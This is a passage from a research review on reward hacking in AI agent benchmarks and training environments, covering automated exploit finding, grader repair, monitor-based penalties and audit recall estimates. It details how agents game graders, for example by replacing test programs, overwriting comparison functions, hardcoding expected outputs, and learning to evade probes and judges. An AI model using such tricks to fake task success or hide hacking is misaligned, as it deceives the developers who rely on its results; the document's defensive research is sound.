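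BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. The ten demonstrations confirm only the flaws they use, and the team gives no precision for the rest. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and one that affects the entire benchmark can matter more than dozens that each affect a single task. Isolation failures, for example, were less common than gaps in scoring logic but tended to expose every task.

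### Repairing and attacking again

The team next gave each exploit and list of flaws to a second coding agent, which repaired the benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then audited the repaired versions and looked for new exploits.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one repair | Main weakness that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 100% | 6% | A long list of guesses still matched some short answers |
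| OSWorld (desktop software) | 100% | 8% | An agent could call a task impossible without giving a reason |
| AgentBench (mixed) | 33% | 15% | Some checks ran in the agent's environment |
| SWE-bench Pro (code repair) | 100% | 23% | Tests ran alongside the agent's code |
| NetArena (computer networks) | 99% | 69% | The agent's code ran inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 100% | 80% | Tests ran alongside the agent's code |
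| SkillsBench (mixed skills) | 90% | 90% | Shared environment |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 100% | 95% | Shared environment |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% | Public data still revealed the answers |
| FrontierSWE (long software projects) | 100% | 100% | Shared environment |

The rate fell by more than half on only the first four benchmarks. The team put these four through up to three rounds of repair and attack, which brought all four rates below 10%. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, meaning BenchJack found no working exploit in the final round.

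The FrontierSWE result is less certain than it looks. The team could not obtain the original software environments and used substitutes that lacked the tasks' files, so several grading scripts crashed before the repair ran. Where the repair did run, the team reports that its attack could also defeat it.

The study measured whether attacks succeeded, but not whether honest solutions still passed. In one MLE-bench competition, a repair blocked both. The benchmark awards medals by comparing a score with a threshold, and the repair required a gold-medal score to exceed the threshold instead of equaling it. The gold threshold in that competition is the maximum score of 1.0, so neither the exploit nor a perfect honest solution can now win gold.

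### Why a shared environment is hard to repair

When the agent and grader share an environment, a repair has to rely on files and programs that the agent may already have changed. On Terminal-Bench, the repair placed the test results between secret random codes so that an agent could not insert false results from outside the codes. But the agent had administrator rights and could replace the program that ran the tests. The replacement's false results then appeared between the codes, and the grader accepted them.

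Other repairs failed because they blocked one form of an attack without removing its cause. SkillsBench's repair deleted suspicious replacement programs below a certain size, so the next attack used larger ones. SWE-bench Verified's repair rejected patches containing certain files that the testing software loads automatically. The next attack put its code in an ordinary project file.

A more reliable design copies the agent's finished work into a separate environment and grades it there. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much cheating this change alone would prevent. They took 178 task packages on which agents had cheated, drawn from three benchmarks, and checked which of the agents' methods separate grading would have blocked. It would have stopped agents from seeing hidden information, altering the grader, slipping in extra files or forging the score in 82%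 to 95% of the tasks affected by each method. It would not have blocked any method that relied on the grader treating a crash as a pass or checking the wrong thing.

Separation also has limits in MLE-bench, where a repair moved the private answers out of the agent's reach, but an agent could still reconstruct them from the public competition data. In coding tasks, the agent and the grader are hard to separate completely because the grader has to run the agent's code. In a theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the grader rebuilt the agent's project in a separate environment, but a setting in the project turned off an essential part of the proof checker, so an invalid proof passed.

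### A training run with declared cheats

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to find exploits. They do a preliminary training run in which they prompt the model to look for unintended exploits, write the word "CHEAT" with an explanation whenever it finds one, and then use it. Training rewards successful exploits as usual, so the model gets better at finding and using them, but the model also labels them.

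The developer searches the run records for the label, checks whether each reported exploit is real, and repairs the environment. The developer can also add a bonus for each real exploit and a small penalty for each false report. Training continues until no new exploits appear, and then the developer starts the real run with an ordinary prompt.

This method doesn't require an auditor to understand the grader's code. It also applies the same pressure as the real run, so it should find exploits that the model can reach. But the researcher who proposed it reports only that it worked in one environment, and says it was barely tested. The researcher doesn't report how many exploits it found, how many the model used without declaring them, or whether the later run was free of cheating. Nor does the researcher compare it with simply prompting a model to look for exploits, which the researcher thinks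 might find many of them.

The main risk is that the model cheats without saying so. Without the bonus, declaring a cheat doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training preserves the habit. A model may also learn an exploit without reasoning about it. If human raters reward flattery, for example, the model may become more flattering without ever treating this as a cheat. It is especially unlikely to declare a tendency it had before training. The method therefore works better for exploits that take deliberate planning, such as changing a test file, than for gradual changes in style.

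*MiMo-V2.6* used a related method on a larger scale. Before the main run, a "hack agent" attacked the training environments and found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing cleanup did not cover. They repeated the process until the agent found no exploits in any environment, and they continued to audit during training.

### Would an ordinary model use the exploit?

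Showing that a flaw can be exploited does not show that an ordinary model will exploit it. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using BenchJack's exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of those exploits hard to devise. BenchJack could study the grader's code and revise its attack after each failure, whereas a model in a normal test usually has much less information and only one attempt.

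Agents may not use an exploit even when it is easy. In one task from Zheng and colleagues, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer, but the answers were available online. One agent matched the records itself, while another downloaded the answers and copied them. Both received full marks, so an auditor can tell which score was earned only by reading the logs of the runs.

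In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often models use a flaw that nobody has mentioned to them. They planted flaws in 21 text games and gave 12 models access to the files that contained them. Each run consisted of three games, and on average the models used a flaw in 17.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in the games' rules in 34.8% of runs, but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%.

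In a separate experiment, five models generally cheated more on harder games. An explicit ban reduced cheating but did not end it. The measured rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any model that opened a hidden solution file as cheating, even if it was only exploring.

Models also use leaked answers during real training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models, without being told to cheat, retrieved published fixes from a project's history and copied working code from leftover files.

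Training strongly rewards even a rare exploit. If one of eight attempts passes by cheating and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about +2.6. Developers therefore have good reason to repair a demonstrated flaw before training, even if no model has used it yet.

### When the search finds nothing

When a search fails, the task may be sound or the search may have been too weak. BenchJack's first attack on AgentBench scored zero on the tasks that involve operating a computer. After the database flaw was repaired, the next attack succeeded on 135 of those tasks by exploiting checks that still ran in the agent's environment. Buntz (2026) reported in April, in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that the same team's exploit had reached 73% on OSWorld. With further work, the team raised this to 100% by the time of the BenchJack paper.

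A model can find many more exploits when it can see the grader's code. Zeng and colleagues used models to find and repair exploits in 102 command-line tasks, then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attack each repaired version three times. Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 18 tasks without the grader's code and on 73 with it, so the search without the code missed at least 55 tasks that the same model could exploit.

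Repeating a search doesn't necessarily help either. Zheng and colleagues tested BenchJack's scan on exploits that agents had already used, with the demonstration stage turned off. Five scans combined found the complete exploit in 94% of cases on ClawsBench, but in only 25% on SkillsBench and 23% on Terminal-Bench 3. The ClawsBench tasks are all variants of one environment, so that result may not carry over. On Terminal-Bench 3, a single scan found 19% on average, and four more added only about four percentage points because the scans kept finding the same flaws.

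Zheng and colleagues compared BenchJack with their own tool and had to translate its findings into their own categories, which may have lowered BenchJack's score. However, two of BenchJack's authors were also on their team. BenchJack might have found more of the exploits with its third stage turned on.

A report that a search found no exploits is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which model searched, how many attempts it made, and whether it could read the grader's code. Even then, the result may not hold for a stronger model. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained groups of cooperating agents, audited its environments before training began. It kept auditing as the agents became more capable, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of these fixes were for leaked answers and others were for broken tasks.

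## Can a flawed grader be repaired without breaking the task?

A demonstrated exploit shows that a grader has to change, but not how. The repaired grader must fail wrong solutions and still pass every legitimate one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by rejecting every solution or accepting every solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition of a valid task, in which a solution passes if and only if it satisfies the instruction.

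Nobody can fully check whether a repair fixes the grader without breaking the task, because a task has countless right and wrong solutions. In practice, developers test a repair on known exploits, which should now fail, and on known honest solutions, which should still pass. The BenchJack study tested its repairs only on known exploits.

### Checking that a wrong patch is wrong

To test a repair to a grader, a developer needs exploits that are actually wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, collected such exploits for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue (the user's description of the problem), the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labeled as the fix it must not submit. It proposed up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan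 then ran the 127 patches in which the model was most confident.

Of these, 25 passed, across 14 tasks, so the June version of the paper reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. The November version corrects this to 11 (22.4%), because on the other three tasks every patch that passed was a copy of the reference solution with at most trivial changes.

For the remaining 11 tasks, another model wrote scripts that call the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan compared each patch's results with those of the reference solution. Of 20 patches, 18 behaved differently on at least one input. One returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever data it received. Another changed its behavior only while one of two named tests was running.

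The number of hackable tasks depends heavily on the attacker. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs. When Rajan hid the excerpt of the reference solution, the model exploited 14, 18 and 15, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. If a fix is small, the shortest passing patch may be the right one, though the model may also have memorized it.

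A patch can also differ from the reference solution and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue lowers Sonnet 4's total to 4 of 49 tasks and Sonnet 5.5's to about 11.

Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training set, and got a usable result on 16. The grader accepted a supposed exploit on four of those. On two of the four, every passing patch apparently took the same approach as the reference solution, so the grader accepted a real exploit on between two and four tasks.

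### Do agents score higher on hackable tasks?

If weak tests inflate scores, agents should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan looked for this effect in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Pass rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the original 14 flagged tasks than on other tasks of the same difficulty, and the flagged tasks had the higher pass rate in 123 of the 134 submissions.

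This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every submission attempted the same 49 tasks, all from two projects, the astronomy library astropy and the web framework django. If the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easy, nearly every submission will do better on them. Adding submissions doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of tasks.

A better test is how often 14 tasks picked at random would produce as large a gap. Rajan drew 2,000 random sets with the same mix of difficulty, and 8% of them produced a gap at least that large. Without the three mistaken flags, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and a quarter of random sets had a gap at least that large.

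Sonnet 5.5's 28 hackable tasks had a much larger gap of 28.6 points, which almost no random set matched. But the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could produce any passing patch, right or wrong, had a gap of 27.1 points. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy a task is to pass by any means. Rajan then pooled three runs of the attack and compared hackable tasks only with other tasks that the attacker could pass. Random sets matched the gap in 1.4% of draws, which is modest evidence that weak tests raise scores, though a correlation like this can't replace checking the exploits themselves.

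### Running the new tests

Rajan's repair method adds tests to the grader. For each of 11 tasks that a quality score had marked for repair, a model wrote tests that were supposed to fail on a particular exploit. A model judge then read each test and decided whether it would block the exploit. Running the test on both the reference solution and the exploit gives a firmer answer:

| Reference solution | Exploit | Effect of adding the test |
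|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The grader now blocks the exploit |
| Passes | Passes | Nothing changes |
| Fails | Fails | The grader blocks the exploit but also rejects correct work |
| Fails | Passes | The grader rejects correct work and still accepts the exploit |

The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 generated tests that gave a clear result on it. One test required a function to decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them. Another referred to a class by a name that the test file had not imported. Adding either test would have made the task impossible for an honest agent. A developer who checked only whether the exploit still worked might have counted the repair as a success.

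When the tests weren't run during repair, a quality score that relied on the judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. When Rajan discarded tests that failed on the reference solution and let the model try again, the score still rated 9 as repaired, which is the number reported in the June paper. For the November version, Rajan checked these ratings by running the tests. Three of the 11 tasks had never been hackable. Of the other eight, the judge had rated seven as repaired in the run without execution, but only one of those seven had actually been repaired.

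The judge approved 92 tests across four versions of the method, and running the tests could check 61 of those verdicts. It confirmed 31 of them, a precision of 51%. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference solution, and 16 passed on both the reference solution and the exploit, so they failed to block the exploit. In the runs that first tried each test on the reference solution, precision rose to 62%, and every remaining error was a test that failed to block the exploit. The developer has to run the exploit as well to catch those errors.

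Execution can also go wrong without an error message. In Rajan's later runs, the method read its exploits from a file that another experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it targeted were not the verified ones. A separate script applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest, and ran the tests anyway. Because of the overwritten file, the confirmed repairs in those runs (at most two of eight tasks) are weak evidence of how well the method can work. Rajan now treats a patch that doesn't apply in full as an error, and a test that doesn't run as a failure.

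The results are much better when both checks work. Rajan examined the run records used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, and found 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests. Models decided which fixes were wrong, with no human labels. For 290 of them, a model also wrote a new test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails.

Even these 290 tests may reject some legitimate solutions. A test that passes on the reference solution may still require an incidental detail of it, like the function name in pylint-4551. To check for this, a developer needs other legitimate solutions to the same task.

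### Attacking the repaired grader

Zeng and colleagues built an automatic repair process that uses such solutions. Their audit of command-line tasks had also shown that one repair is often not enough, because blocking one trick may leave others open. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents instead built empty software packages with the required names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replaced the tool that lists the resolutions with a script that prints them.

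The process first separates the grader from the agent. It runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, records which files change, and lists the files a solution should produce. From then on, it copies only the listed files into a clean environment and grades them there. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder.

The system then repeats three steps for up to 15 rounds:

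1. A model that can read the grader's code makes up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. A judge model checks whether a passing attempt is an exploit or an honest solution.
2. The model reads the successful attack and changes the grader, the environment or the list of files. It may not change the instruction.
3. The proposed repair has to pass three gates. A reviewing model rejects changes that weaken the tests or alter what counts as completing the task. Every honest solution collected so far must still pass. Finally, a model that sees only the ordinary instruction has to solve the task from scratch.

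If a repair fails a gate, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the next round attacks the repaired version.

GPT-5.6-Luna did the attacking and repairing on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. The researchers then had stronger models attack the results, three times per task in each condition. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5:

| Attempts that succeeded | Original tasks | After separation | After all repairs |
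|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone removed most of the attacks that relied on published exploits, but it barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader. Repairs lowered that attacker's success rate to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, with smaller gains as the rounds went on. A model in training usually can't read the grader, but it makes many more than three attempts and learns from every reward, so the 12.1% may understate the remaining risk.

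One task, a bug in astropy, shows how the rounds build on each other. The first repair copied only the file that the agent has to edit, and added new tests. The attacker then replaced the tests' comparison function with one that does nothing. The next repair added a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too while the tests were running. After several more rounds, all three of Opus 5's attacks on this task failed, even with the grader's code.

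The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version and then making a single repair, using the same gates. Opus 5's attacks with the grader's code succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the repeated process. Some of the repeated process's advantage may come from extra computation, because it cost about $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair.

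The gates had a large effect on whether legitimate solutions still passed, the second condition. Without any gates, honest success fell to 71.2%. Attacks with the grader's code also fell, to 57.5%, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred the repairs made without gates, even though they broke more tasks.

Removing only the replay of old solutions lowered honest success to 87.6%, while removing either of the other two gates didn't lower it. The gates evidently overlap, but the fresh attempt did catch mistakes that replay missed. In a task about an image classifier, one repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A fresh attempt then failed because it used `cli_tool.py`, which was no longer on the list. The next version of the repair put the file back on the list.

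The loss of honest success was small on Terminal Bench but larger on 155 automatically generated tasks from a collection called SETA, where Opus 5's rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 84.5%. The measure counts every pass by a model that was asked to work honestly, so some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old graders accepted.

The researchers also chose tasks that the repairing model could solve when it had the reference solution as a hint. If a task were beyond the model's ability, the fresh attempt would always fail and the process would reject every repair, even a good one. A developer could have a stronger model or a human expert make the fresh attempt instead, if one can solve the task.

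### Keeping, repairing or dropping a task

Some tasks don't need a repair, and others aren't worth one. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, automated audits flagged 200 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks in the last round of checks, and 23 engineers investigated every flag. They left 43 of the tasks unchanged, repaired 68 and dropped 89. Wider reviews led to repairs of many unflagged tasks as well. The totals show that the decision depended mostly on the kind of defect:

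| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

An omitted requirement is usually easy to add to the instruction in a sentence. In one task, the tests required the name `Sample`, but agents that followed the instruction reported `Sample.app`. The new instruction states that the `.app` suffix must be removed. When a test depended on how the developers happened to write their solution, the engineers dropped the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the solution.

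Dan and colleagues tested the engineers' edits with a method similar to Zeng and colleagues' fresh attempt, but they used people. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instruction. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The engineers chose not to write new tests, so they dropped nearly every task whose tests they had identified as weak, but many other tasks with weak tests remained. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 tasks in the new version and found exploits on 23, each confirmed with an additional test that the reference solution passes. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan could not establish whether it was wrong. After 404 hours of engineers' work, the benchmark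 was much fairer to correct solutions but still accepted many incorrect ones.

A weighted quality score is a poor way to decide which tasks to keep. Rajan's score combined four measures, including how often exploits passed, and at least two of the 11 hackable tasks scored well enough to be kept unchanged. A proven exploit is reason enough to repair a training task, however good its other scores. If no repair passes both the exploit check and the honest-solution check, dropping the task is safer than training on it. But hard tasks are more likely to be dropped, because they have few honest solutions to test a repair with, so a developer that drops every task it can't repair may be left with an easier training set.

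### When training has already started

Some exploits appear only after training has made the model better at finding them. Developers can run a detector on each attempt during training, but it will miss some exploits and flag some honest work. They can cut a flagged attempt's reward or exclude the attempt from training. They can also drop the task or repair its grader.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared all four responses using one detector, which looks at what an attempt's code does, such as editing a test or reading a file of stored answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which had already seen examples of hacking, on 256 coding tasks with known flaws. They then tested it on 120 new tasks whose graders still had such flaws, and counted only correct solutions as successes.

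| Response to a flagged attempt | Hacks among training attempts | New tasks solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Drop the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalize the attempt | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Screen out the attempt | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the grader and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Dropping tasks failed because the model makes 16 attempts at each task, and a single flagged attempt removes the task. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, a task with 16 honest attempts has a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of being dropped each time it comes up. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks were left. The flagged hacks also kept their rewards, so the model still learned from them.

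Penalizing flagged solutions stopped the hacking, but it penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks because the detector also flagged correct programs that ran too slowly. Screening out flagged solutions avoided penalizing those programs, but on hard tasks it often removed every passing attempt, and 18.2% of groups then provided no training signal.

False alarms are less of a problem for repair because a new grader must pass two checks: it has to reject the flagged attempt and still accept the reference solution. If the flagged attempt was honest, a fair grader should treat the two alike, so no fair repair can pass both checks. The detector raised 448 false alarms in two training runs, and the checks rejected every resulting repair. An unfair repair could still pass by testing for an accidental detail that differs between the two honest solutions.

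The advantage of repair over screening is uncertain, because the difference is barely significant across the 120 test tasks and Lu and colleagues appear to have trained only one model for each approach. The evidence for repairing early is stronger. When they began repairing graders halfway through a run, when the model already hacked often, hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders.

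*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared screening with penalties more thoroughly, repeating each experiment ten times. The model being trained could cheat on programming problems by redefining the function that ran the tests. The detectors were a language model that judged the answer and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. With ordinary penalties from either detector, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

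A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. The researchers simulated detectors that made random mistakes in 10% or 30% of cases, and these did as well as or better than real detectors with equal or higher accuracy. A solution that passed the tests earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of those points if the detector flagged it as a hack. With random errors in 10% of cases, a hack earned an average of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

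Real detectors, unlike the simulated ones, make errors that a model can learn to exploit. When the language model judge supervised training, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and these hacks were slightly more likely to escape detection. The model also became harder to catch. In three runs, the supervising judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

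When a probe triggered the penalty, the model learned to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detected its hacks. Screening prevented this, because a discarded attempt doesn't train the model to avoid the probe. But in some screened runs, the model still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. When the detector was a language model, screening had no advantage over the penalty.

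Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with the harshest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers that satisfied the probe. Wong and colleagues recommend screening if the detector is a probe and a more capable judge if it is a language model. They also found that easier problems reduce hacking, since a model that can earn the reward by solving the problem has less to gain from hacking. Without any detector, every run on the hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

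Penalties have worked better in other experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), they brought hacking below 20% while real performance kept improving, but the developer had access to the true results when deciding what to penalize. Another method that worked was removing hacking examples from the data used before reinforcement learning. Even a few such examples can matter. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking appeared in only 1.2% of the records used to prepare six models, and two of the models began to hack within 100 training steps.

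In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), penalties based on probes held reward hacking near zero in all three runs, unlike in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Building the probe's score directly into the training objective was less reliable. By step 720, detectors used this way no longer flagged known hacks at their original thresholds.

The evidence a detector uses seems to matter more than the choice between screening and penalties. Lu and colleagues also tried penalties from a language model that read the trained model's reasoning and code. With these penalties, hacks made up 39.6% of attempts, slightly more than with no detector. One attempt loaded the stored answers and described this as "preheating" a cache, and the language model let it pass. That description does not affect a detector that checks which files the code reads.

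But a detector that watches for tampering misses wrong solutions that pass weak tests. Lu and colleagues trained on 32 more tasks, each with secure graders but only two or three test cases. On one number problem, both public examples (3 and 7) had the answer 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. It hadn't touched any files, so the detector reported nothing. The researchers then ran different passing attempts on new inputs. Where the outputs differed, a model proposed more test inputs, and the reference solution supplied the correct answers. This reduced hacking on these tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

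## What do audits miss, and how would anyone know?

An audit's recall is harder to measure than its precision, because nobody has a complete list of the defects it missed. For example, Tu and colleagues measured a pooled recall of 83% for five models, but only against defects that experts had found. If the list of known defects comes from another model auditor, the result mostly measures how often the two auditors agree.

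A list of defects may also contain entries that are not defects. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a model auditor on 110 short Python programs that had passed a problem's visible tests but failed its hidden ones. The auditor read each program eight times and flagged 30% of them at least once. Auditors from three model families all failed to flag the same 57 programs. Two models later judged that for 44 of those 57, the problem's text does not settle what result the hidden test should expect. Some of these programs may be reasonable answers to an ambiguous problem, so the auditor's recall on real bugs may be higher than 30%. This is tentative, because Dong added the analysis after seeing the results, and one of the two models was the agent that had run the study.

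### Planting known defects

Testers can avoid an incomplete list by planting defects themselves. In another of Dong's experiments, 140 scientific data items each contained a planted defect. A conventional program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92, a model auditor flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112, or 80%.

The auditor also flagged 2.9% of the supposedly clean items. Dong read the flags on clean items in this experiment and a related one, and found that some were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced real defects while building the items. A tester who counts every flag on a supposedly clean item as a false alarm will therefore underestimate the auditor's precision.

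Recall on planted defects applies only to the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which planted violations of coded rules in the run records of financial agents. On records with two violations, two model auditors reported exactly one in 62% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and setting, and both in at most 33%. The instructions did not explicitly ask for several findings, so a clearer prompt might improve the results.

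Real mistakes make better test material than invented ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues tested software inspectors on four requirements documents, putting back into each one 15 to 29 defects that developers had made while writing it or had discovered later in the project. Wang and colleagues similarly tested their auditor on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers later repaired. Such tests still leave out any kind of defect that nobody has noticed.

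### Sampling the items that passed

A random sample of the items that the audit did not flag can reveal defects that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers check each sampled item carefully, then apply the sample's defect rate to all the unflagged items to estimate how many defective ones the audit missed.

Suppose an audit flags 500 of 10,000 items. If the rates match those in Land and Bikel's study, 81% of the flagged items are flawed, and so are 3% of the other 9,500. The audit has found 405 flawed items and missed 285, so its recall is 405 ÷ (405 + 285), or about 59%. A 3% defect rate among unflagged items lowers recall this much because there are 19 times as many of them as flagged ones.

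The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 200 unflagged items and find six flawed, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts recall between 40% and 76%. If they check 2,000 and find 60 flawed, the range for recall narrows to 53% to 65%.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimates. If they notice only half of the flawed items in the sample, they will estimate a defect rate of 1.5% and a recall of 74%. The risk is greater when a model does the reviewing, because it may overlook the same defects as the auditor.

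Many audits skip this step. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, looked for wrong keys among questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. The paper acknowledges that this finds errors efficiently but, without a random sample, does not measure the overall error rate. In about 95 further cases, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the key could not be proved wrong. A random sample would also contain such cases, so recall should be estimated as a range, calculated once with the undecided items counted as flawed and once with them counted as sound.

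### Comparing two auditors

Two auditors working separately can provide an estimate without anyone checking the unflagged items. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the first auditor finds n₁ real defects, the second finds n₂, and m defects appear on both lists, the total number of defects is approximately

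N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

The formula assumes that the second auditor is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first found it. The second auditor should then find the same share of the defects the first found as of all defects. Suppose the first auditor finds 60 defects, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second found half of the defects the first found, so its 50 findings should be about half of the total, which makes N about 100. Together the auditors found 80 (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

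Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose there really are 100 defects, but both auditors tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so that their lists have 40 defects in common:

| | On both lists | Found by either auditor | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | 30 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Auditors with shared blind spots | 40 | 70 | 75 | 100 |

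In the second row, the auditors found only 70 of the 100 defects but appear to have found 70 of 75 (93%). The audit looks more complete as their blind spots overlap more.

False findings have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. Two auditors rarely report the same nonexistent defect, so false findings lengthen both lists but add little to the overlap. The estimate also rises if reviewers miss that two differently worded findings describe the same defect. Someone therefore has to confirm and match the findings before using the formula.

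In Dong's data experiment, 45 planted faults were on both lists, so the formula gives 92 × 65 ÷ 45, or about 133, close to the true total of 140. The conventional program and the model worked in very different ways, which probably made the estimate more accurate.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much that difference can matter. It estimates how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. Two logs lost records in the same outages. A third source, the final state of the environment, was unaffected by outages but did not show actions that the agent later undid. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three sources, but in only 10 with the two logs alone. In simulations where the sources' gaps overlapped in ways the method did not allow for, the estimates failed and nothing in the output showed it.

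A task audit could sensibly pair an auditor that reads the files with one that attacks the grader, rather than use two models with the same prompt. Even then, the result may be too imprecise to use. Theodoro mentions an earlier project in which model judges counted label errors, and the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

### How often models make the same mistake

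The chance that two auditors both miss a defect depends on how often each one misses and on how strongly their misses are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for missed defects:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two auditors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each auditor independently misses 30% of defects, 9% of defects escape both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 17% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to about 14%, while halving each auditor's miss rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to about 7%.

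Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second auditor from another company therefore adds little protection unless it is also accurate.

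Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Adding models has rapidly diminishing returns because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which comes to 2.18 for these nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

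Repeated readings by the same model also overlap in the defects they catch. A single reading by Dong's auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30%. If the eight readings had been independent, they would have caught about 60%. The extra readings also raised the share of correct programs flagged to 16%.

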